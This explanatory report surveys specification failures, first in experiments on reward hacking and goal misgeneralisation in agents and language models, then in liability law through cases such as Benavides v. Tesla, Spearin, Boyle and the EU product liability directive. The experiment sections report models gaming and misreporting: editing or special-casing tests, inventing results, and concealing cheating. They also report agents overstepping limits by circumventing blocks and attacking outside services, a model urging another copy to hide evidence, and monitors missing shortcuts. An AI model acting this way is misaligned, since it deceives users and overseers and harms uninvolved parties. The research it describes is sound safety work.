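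## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Outsiders can't tell how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars handled correctly. In a laboratory, researchers can put the same system in the same situation hundreds of times, change one instruction, and count the failures again. They also write the specification themselves, so they know its exact wording.

Many of the systems in these experiments learned through *reinforcement learning*. The system, called an agent, tries out actions, and a program scores them with a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Nobody writes rules for the agent's behaviour, so the reward serves as the specification, and it can depend only on what a computer can measure. For an agent that writes software, the reward often comes from a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs that correct code should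 give. If the code must recognise prime numbers, for example, the suite might check only a few dozen numbers.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

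This is an example of *specification gaming*. The agent learned by trial and error to score well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. A synthesis algorithm calculated a similar result for the two robots in the maze. The agent's failure was semantic because the game registered every target correctly, but the score did not include finishing the race.

OpenAI suggested having people demonstrate the task or rate the agent's attempts, but a person's rating is also a measurement and can be wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer. That failure was syntactic, since "grabbed" was tied to a view that didn't reliably show whether the claw held the ball. Specification gaming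 can therefore exploit either syntactic or semantic flaws.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

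They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. To distinguish it from simple incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other that it is a mere device following a fixed policy d:

**p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)**

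**p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)**

Here η is the probability assigned to each reward or policy before seeing the path. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but doesn't require it to have a desire or any internal representation of a goal.

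Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will pick up some coins on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the agent was better at staying alive.

The three questions don't classify this failure neatly. The reward matched what the designers meant in both the old and new levels, and the program that computed it never counted anything else as a coin. That leaves question 1. The agent does depart from its objective, but no programmer made a mistake, and the agent's behaviour during training gave no sign of a departure.

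The failure can be called semantic if the training levels count as part of the specification, since the reward and the levels together did not settle whether the agent should pursue the coin or the right-hand end. This reading fits the fact that Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour without changing the reward, by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. But the reading stretches the definition of semantic failure, because the rule about the coin was correct.

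In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials). Nothing in training had determined whether the colour or the shape mattered, so they call this misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

Examples can also outweigh a correct written instruction. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks for each unknown value before answering. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

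### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

A language model that writes software usually has two specifications, a description in words and a set of tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made the two conflict. They took tasks from two established collections and used a language model to alter the tests, producing one version in which a single test requires a wrong answer and another in which two tests require different answers to the same question. They told the models being tested to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A program that follows the description can't pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model takes a shortcut.

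ImpossibleBench gives language models coding tasks whose tests conflict with the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. It uses 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter contest problems, each in one version with a wrong test and another with contradictory tests. With one wrong test, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some models changed the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested cases differently from other inputs.

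A few passes may have been legitimate. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Zhong and colleagues also had no standard solutions for checking the altered contest problems. Neither point can explain the rates of 50% or more on the software tasks, where they did run such checks.

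*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as processing data or searching logs. Unlike impossible tasks, these could be completed honestly, but models could also take shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file left nearby. "Reward hacking" is a common name for specification gaming that targets the scoring itself. The rate of shortcuts ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If every step in a chain of tasks counts separately, each model attempted 180 tasks, and 13.9% corresponds to 25 of them. Zero in 180 is a good result, but a model with a true rate of 1% would achieve it about one time in six.

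Models also take shortcuts outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

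Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of taking shortcuts rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Thaman found a similar contrast between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and R1-Zero (13.9%), which share a base design but had different later training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to take a shortcut. Reinforcement learning probably contributes to the increase, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect.

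### Two reports from METR

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the same behaviour while trying to measure something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 took shortcuts in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, and on one of those tasks it eventually appeared in every run. The models could read the whole scoring program in the second collection, which may have prompted the shortcuts, but the tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different software. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for a high score, yet METR knew of only one who cheated in a similar way.

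In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested with the same software, but did not publish a rate. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for the model also acknowledges instances of cheating.

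The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Every row uses the same runs, but the estimates differ more than twentyfold depending on what one decides the tasks were meant to test. METR's own definition of cheating includes strategies "disallowed by the task", so METR too has to judge whether the task's designer would accept each solution.

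It can be difficult to judge whether a model has missed the point of a task, because the same action can be a shortcut in a test and good practice elsewhere. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known coding test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successes as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieving solutions undermines a test of ability, but a programmer at work who uses a published fix for a bug has usually done what her employer wanted.

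### Knowing what was meant

Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so researchers can ask them about it. After o3 planned a shortcut in one task, METR asked it, "Does the above plan or action adhere to the user's intention in this task?" The model answered no in all ten trials.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what users wanted. This makes the ten answers more informative, because o3 didn't simply answer no whenever someone questioned it. At least on that task, it could identify the plan as unwanted, so a better explanation of the user's wishes would only have given it information it could already infer.

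Because the question came after the plan, the answer shows that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had done so when it chose the plan. The model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before acting, is better evidence of what it recognised at that point. METR and OpenAI ran an automated classifier over 2,752 earlier requests to o3, and METR read the 15 that scored highest and 10 chosen at random. The flagged ones contained reasoning about shortcuts, similar to what o3 wrote openly in its answers. Such a small sample can't show how many cases the classifier missed.

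A model may explain why it took a shortcut without admitting that the shortcut was wrong. Thaman found that models stated a rationale in 72% of the episodes, but they often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented performance figures for a program it hadn't built and described this as prioritizing a valid submission in limited time. The model evidently chose the shortcut deliberately, but its explanation doesn't show whether it considered the choice wrong.

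More recent tests give less reason to rely on models' own accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems and restricted the methods they could use. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked, the models didn't reliably report what they had done, and they often hadn't reasoned about it in their chain of thought. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

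This seems to conflict with an earlier finding in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Both results could be right if many of the shortcuts in AISI's tests were simple enough to take without written reasoning.

A model's admission that its shortcut was unwanted is better evidence than a denial, because it shows that the model can distinguish meeting the specification from doing what was intended. A model that denies the shortcut was unwanted may have misunderstood the task, may disagree about an unclear rule, or may be giving the answer it has learned people like.

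Researchers can also test what a model follows by observing its behaviour rather than asking it to describe itself. Rogero summarises an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency increased as training progressed.

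These results also complicate the classification. The written instructions in ImpossibleBench expressed what people meant and even covered the case of a faulty test, so the answer to question 3 is yes. The answer to question 1 is no, because the model didn't follow those instructions, but no line of code contains the mistake. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, and treats the behaviour as a habit learned in training, where shortcuts probably did earn reward. If so, a semantic failure in the training objective later led the model to violate a sound specification.

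METR describes the models as seeming "misaligned with the user's goals", but also suggests that they may see the tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Evidence from ordinary use helps to test this milder explanation, because a customer's project isn't a game. Rogero cites a Transluce review of real conversations between people and coding agents, which found that lying about having succeeded and weakening the checks on the work were both common. Nearly 2% of the conversations contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to tests, although the review's categories are broader than specification gaming.

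### What changed the rates

Saying more clearly what the user wants has widely varying effects, though it might be expected to make little difference if the model can already tell.

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | o3, contest problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
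| "Please do not cheat" | o3, one METR task | 80% | 80% |
| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

The first three rows and the last two come from Zhong and colleagues, and all use contradictory tests. Their loosest instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so in some of those passes the model was obeying one of two conflicting instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% even without the instruction to pass the tests. The strict version told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

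METR's instructions were more general. It tried o3 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan for a shortcut. According to Rogero's overview, the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 95% when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and 80% when it asked o3 not to cheat. The rate was 70% when METR asked o3 not to reward hack, and also when it said the work would support Alzheimer's research and asked for no shortcuts. With 20 trials each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an informal comparison of five models on LessWrong, also found that o3 took shortcuts the most, often against instructions.

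Specific instructions may work better than general ones because they name the action to avoid or offer an alternative. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which shortcut to avoid in each setting, the rate at which they took it fell almost to zero for the sales agents but only slightly in the coding problems. The researchers point out that real users couldn't write such precise warnings because they don't know every possible shortcut in advance.

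Permission to give up reduced shortcuts much more in some models than in others. In ImpossibleBench, the effect was large for GPT-5 and o3 but small for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found strong reductions for models from OpenAI and xAI, and no effect or a slight increase for the rest. In a task where a blank file replaced one set of instructions, permission to skip it brought the rate of made-up answers below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was 7%. The designers of the original tasks had perhaps left out a case, since they defined success but didn't say what to do if it was impossible. Where adding that case removes most of the shortcuts, the failure looks much more like an ordinary semantic one.

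Stricter test environments limit opportunities for shortcuts instead of relying on the model to avoid them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated shortcuts in ImpossibleBench, but models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented models from editing them, the method used in over 79% of the Claude models' shortcuts. Thaman's changes to the environment, such as removing access to files the agent didn't need, cut the shortcut rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing the number of correct solutions. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

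Blocking one method can lead an agent to look for another. According to Rogero, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. He also describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other targets in July 2026, apparently while looking for ways to do better on a test. These attacks harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

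Studies disagree about whether harder tasks lead to more shortcuts. Thaman found that models that took almost no shortcuts on standard tasks took more on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more shortcuts when the original task was easier. But they tested impossible versions of the tasks, which no program could pass without a shortcut, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Rogero also considers the evidence mixed on whether more capable models take shortcuts more often.

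Developers can also change the training. METR warns that penalising every detected shortcut may teach a model to take shortcuts that the monitor can't see. It would prefer developers to repair the scoring program each time they find a weakness. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in contest problems but only 42% to 65% in software projects. One missed a violation because the model being monitored had justified it as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

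Another method, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that shortcuts are acceptable. A model that takes one is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward disobedience. Rogero reports that this reduced other bad behaviour that models pick up when they learn to cheat, but that the method has known gaps and why it works is not well understood.

A falling rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But in some incidents that OpenAI had shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to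 approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Counting failures in teams of agents

Some systems divide a job among several language-model agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) had six experts study records of such systems at work and sort the failures into 14 types. They refined the definitions until different readers largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). About 42% of the failures were "specification issues", 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were problems with checking the result.

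The largest type within the 42% is repeating completed steps, at 17% of all failures. Another 11% are cases where an agent disobeyed the task specification, and 10% are failures to recognise when to stop. When an agent disobeys a clear and correct specification, the specification is not at fault. Failures to ask for clarification, at about 12%, are counted as misalignment between agents, although agents often need to ask because a specification is incomplete.

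## How courts and statutes treat specification errors

Courts have to decide who pays for a failure. Unlike researchers, who can classify failures in whatever way suits their study, courts use categories that judges and legislators mostly developed for things simpler than driverless cars.

### Three kinds of defect

Many American courts take their categories from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its volume on products dates from 1998. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook, reprints its definitions of three kinds of defect:

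- A *manufacturing defect* exists when a product "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it.
- A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A *warning defect* exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

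The legal distinction between manufacturing and design defects is a poor match for the distinction between implementation faults and semantic failures, although the two sound similar. The patrol robot example shows the mismatch if each of these mistakes leads to an injury.

| Mistake | Likely legal category | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leaves the factory with a cracked lens and misses an intruder | Manufacturing defect | Syntactic |
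| Every robot's detector misses people who crouch | Design defect | Syntactic |
| Every robot stands in the doorway while it checks a pass, even during a fire | Design defect | Semantic |
| A programmer swaps two steps, so every robot raises the alarm before asking for a pass | Disputed | Implementation fault |
| Nobody tells the buyer that daylight interferes with the laser, and a robot knocks over a ladder | Warning defect, perhaps also design | Syntactic |

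Syntactic failures have no legal category of their own. Like the car industry's standards, the Restatement classifies a mistake by where it came from.

The swapped steps are disputed because "intended design" could mean either the written specification, which every robot departs from, or the program that the company approved and copied, which every robot follows. The idea of a manufacturing defect suits one bad unit in a good batch, not a bug that every copy shares. Floridi and his co-authors made a similar point when they denied that a program can dysfunction. The classification affects what an injured person has to prove. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a claim about design requires evidence of a reasonable alternative. That evidence is easy to find for the swapped steps because the specification itself describes the better design.

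Intent is irrelevant under the design test. Tesla's rolling stop did what its engineers intended, but if a car had hit someone while rolling through a junction, the victim's lawyers could have pointed to an obvious alternative, a complete stop. Conversely, a robot that challenges a guard all night has failed to do what its buyer meant, but if nobody is hurt, there is nothing for product liability to compensate. People can also be hurt when nothing is wrong with the product. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly.

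The older *consumer expectations* test is closer to a test of intent, although the intent is the user's. Under it, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that this was once the main test, but that the 1998 Restatement rejected it and about half the states have abolished or restricted it. Those states prefer a *risk-utility* test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Critics call the older test vague and easy for juries to misuse.

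In the Warsaw case, the passengers' lawyers could argue under a consumer-expectations test that passengers surely expect the spoilers and brakes to work once a plane is on the runway. Under a risk-utility test, they would also have to show that a looser lock would have been safer overall, counting the danger that spoilers might open in the air.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent over to look for it, and drove through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet whose occupants, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then took Tesla to trial.

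WSHB, an American law firm that writes about the case from the defence side, reports that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. That left the claims about design and warnings, so the jury didn't have to decide whether the car departed from Tesla's intended design.

The main design argument concerned where drivers could use Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on while on roads it wasn't designed for, such as the two-lane street where McGee crashed. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the design relied on a domain assumption that drivers would use Autopilot only on suitable roads. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should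 have made this assumption true by restricting Autopilot to those roads.

Tesla relied on warnings in its owner's manual and in messages that appear when a driver activates Autopilot. According to the case-summary publisher Quimbee, these told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The plaintiffs' lawyers also criticized the name "Autopilot". Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that many people have long argued that the name gives a highly misleading impression of what the system can do. If so, the name conflicted with Tesla's more cautious warnings.

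In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award into compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla then asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car wasn't defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries and that Tesla had no duty to warn. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case went to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs argued that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th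 Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the award and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The verdict shows that an American jury can hold a manufacturer liable for an automated system without finding that the system departed from its design. It gives less guidance on which design would have been good enough, because juries don't publish their reasons. The outcome also depended on who was hurt, since under most states' rules a driver whom a jury held two-thirds responsible would recover nothing from Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves.

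### When the buyer writes the specification

Tesla wrote its own specification, but sometimes a buyer writes one and a builder follows it. If that specification is wrong, a court may have to decide which of them bears the loss, as in the leading American case, which concerned a sewer.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor named Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The government's plans required him to move a section of a six-foot-wide brick sewer that ran through the site, and specified the dimensions, material and location of the new section. Spearin followed the plans, and the government accepted the work.

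About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide. Water backed up, the new section broke in several places, and the excavation flooded. Investigators found that a dam at least five feet high in a larger, connected sewer had diverted most of the water into the smaller one. The dam wasn't on any of the plans, and the officials in charge of the contract hadn't known about it. They had known that the sewers sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

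Repairs would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government accepted responsibility for the sewers. The government insisted that they were his responsibility, and after 15 months it cancelled the contract. The Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 in his favour, including the $60,000 profit he would have made.

Justice Louis Brandeis began with the ordinary rule that a builder who agrees to do a job for a fixed price bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties. But a builder who must follow the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in them. By prescribing the sewer in such detail, the government had given an implied warranty that a sewer built that way would be adequate.

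Jackson and Zave's entailment, W, S ⊢ R, describes this well. Spearin had promised S, the sewer in the plans. The government, which chose S, implicitly promised that S would achieve R, a sewer that could carry the water. That promise depended on W, the assumption that the larger sewer was clear. When W proved false, the government had to pay, even though its officials had made an honest mistake.

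The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but the Court held that this did not oblige him "to pass upon their adequacy to accomplish the purpose in view". In engineers' terms, he had to look for discrepancies in the documents, but validating the specification was the owner's job. The Court said Spearin might have borne the risk himself if the plans hadn't prescribed the new section, so a developer relying on the same reasoning would need an equally detailed specification.

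### The helicopter hatch

Spearin and the government were arguing about money under their own contract, but the family of David Boyle, a US Marine, had no part in the contract for the helicopter in which he died. It crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise on 27 April 1983. Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so the water pressed it shut, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000 against the manufacturer.

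In U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

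Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against fighting ability, and that Congress had protected such choices from lawsuits. If contractors were held liable for those choices, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in question. Without the third, contractors would have an incentive to hide risks, because disclosing them might lose the contract and hiding them would carry no penalty.

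Two of Scalia's examples show that a contractor's defence depends on how detailed the specification is. If the government orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, it has made no decision about hatches and the contractor has no defence. If it orders air conditioners and specifies only their cooling capacity, state law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both the specification and the law.

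Much military software that learns from examples would probably resemble the air conditioner. Suppose the army orders a vehicle that must detect 99% of pedestrians, and the vehicle hits someone in a wheelchair. An official approved the percentage, but nobody in government decided how the detector should treat wheelchairs.

The Court sent the case back without finally deciding it, because a jury should normally determine whether the facts meet the conditions, and it wasn't clear that the lower court had respected this.

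Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who hadn't noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also pointed out that the defence protects a contractor who missed a defect, however obvious it was. This is a serious weakness, because the third condition covers only dangers that the contractor knew about, and a contractor who never tests the hatch under water has nothing to disclose. The majority had considered requiring any contractor with more than a minimal part in the design to warn of its risks and mention safer alternatives. It rejected this stricter rule partly because it didn't want to discourage contractors from helping with designs.

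*Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that the family also couldn't sue the government or the officials who approved the hatch's specifications, because they were immune. The government bore the loss in *Spearin* after writing the faulty plans, whereas the injured person bears it when the defence in *Boyle* succeeds.

### A standard that was wrong by a factor of ten

A builder can also promise a result and then rely on someone else's method of achieving it. In 2006 the energy company E.ON invited bids to design and install the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, between England and Scotland, and the Danish builder MT Højgaard won. In its technical requirements, E.ON told the builder to follow J101, an international standard for designing offshore wind turbines, and also stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned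 replacement".

The J101 standard contained an equation for the strength of the grouted joint between the steel pile in the seabed and the piece that carries the tower. One value in the equation was wrong by a factor of about ten, which made the joints seem much stronger than they were. Højgaard followed the standard, and the project's certifier, DNV, approved the design. Estates Gazette reports that the work was finished by February 2009 and that the joints began to fail in 2010. Repairs cost €26.25 million.

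The courts disagreed about who should pay. Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* explains that the trial court found no negligence in Højgaard's design but still held the company liable, because the contract required the work to be fit for its purpose. The Court of Appeal considered the twenty-year clause inconsistent with other terms, including the duty to follow J101, and gave those terms priority. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored Højgaard's liability in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017).

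The Supreme Court said the clause could be read as a promise that the foundations would last twenty years, or only that their design could objectively be expected to last that long. The Court didn't have to choose, because the design failed on either reading. J101 was only a minimum, and the contract made Højgaard responsible for identifying where the work needed a more rigorous design. The Court added that a contractor who agrees to meet stated criteria generally takes the risk that the design can't meet them, even if the customer specified or approved it.

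This outcome differs from the one in *Spearin* because the two builders had promised different things. Spearin promised a sewer of a certain shape in a certain place, while Højgaard promised both to follow J101, a specification, and to deliver a twenty-year design, a requirement. Everyone assumed that following the specification would meet the requirement. When it didn't, the Court held Højgaard to the requirement, the harder promise to keep.

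Companies that buy autonomous systems often write contracts that require both compliance with a standard and a specific result. If a contract says that a shuttle must comply with a safety standard and must stop for every school bus, the supplier could follow the standard and still break the contract. Courts interpret each contract on its own words, though, and a well-advised supplier would try to leave out the second promise.

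### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The directive defines software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* explains. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Under the first half of this test, a product can meet its specification and still be defective.

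Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive bear directly on autonomous systems:

- any reasonably foreseeable use, which would probably include switching on driver assistance on the wrong kind of road;
- the effect of a product's ability to go on learning after its sale;
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it;
- the needs of the particular group of users it is meant for;
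- for a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose.

The last of these comes closest to testing whether the system met the requirement. An emergency braking system exists to prevent collisions, so failing to detect a pedestrian counts against it even if it followed its rules.

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect once the claimant shows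 that one is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For someone hit by a driverless car, the right to evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect, because the logs show whether a rule or a detector was at fault.

A company has several defences:

- The defect probably arose after the product was sold. This fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.
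- The defect resulted from complying with legal requirements.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.
- The defendant made only a component, and the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to the instructions of its manufacturer.

The component maker's defence resembles *Spearin*, since a firm that followed someone else's instructions can pass responsibility to whoever gave them. Unlike the contractor in *Boyle*, the component maker doesn't have to show that it disclosed the dangers it knew of. But here the injured person can still claim from the manufacturer of the whole product, which can't avoid liability by blaming a customer's specification. Only a legal requirement can excuse the manufacturer in that way, and a contract can't limit its liability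 to the victim.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim also isn't reduced when a third party's carelessness contributes to damage caused by a defect. If Autopilot had been found defective under these rules, McGee's conduct would not have lowered Tesla's share to a third, as it did with the Florida jury, although the victims' own fault could have reduced it. The directive covers only death, personal injury, and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes, so E.ON could not have used it to recover the cost of its foundations.

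### The careful and competent driver

The directive leaves courts to work out what safety people may expect. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard, but for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. A vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

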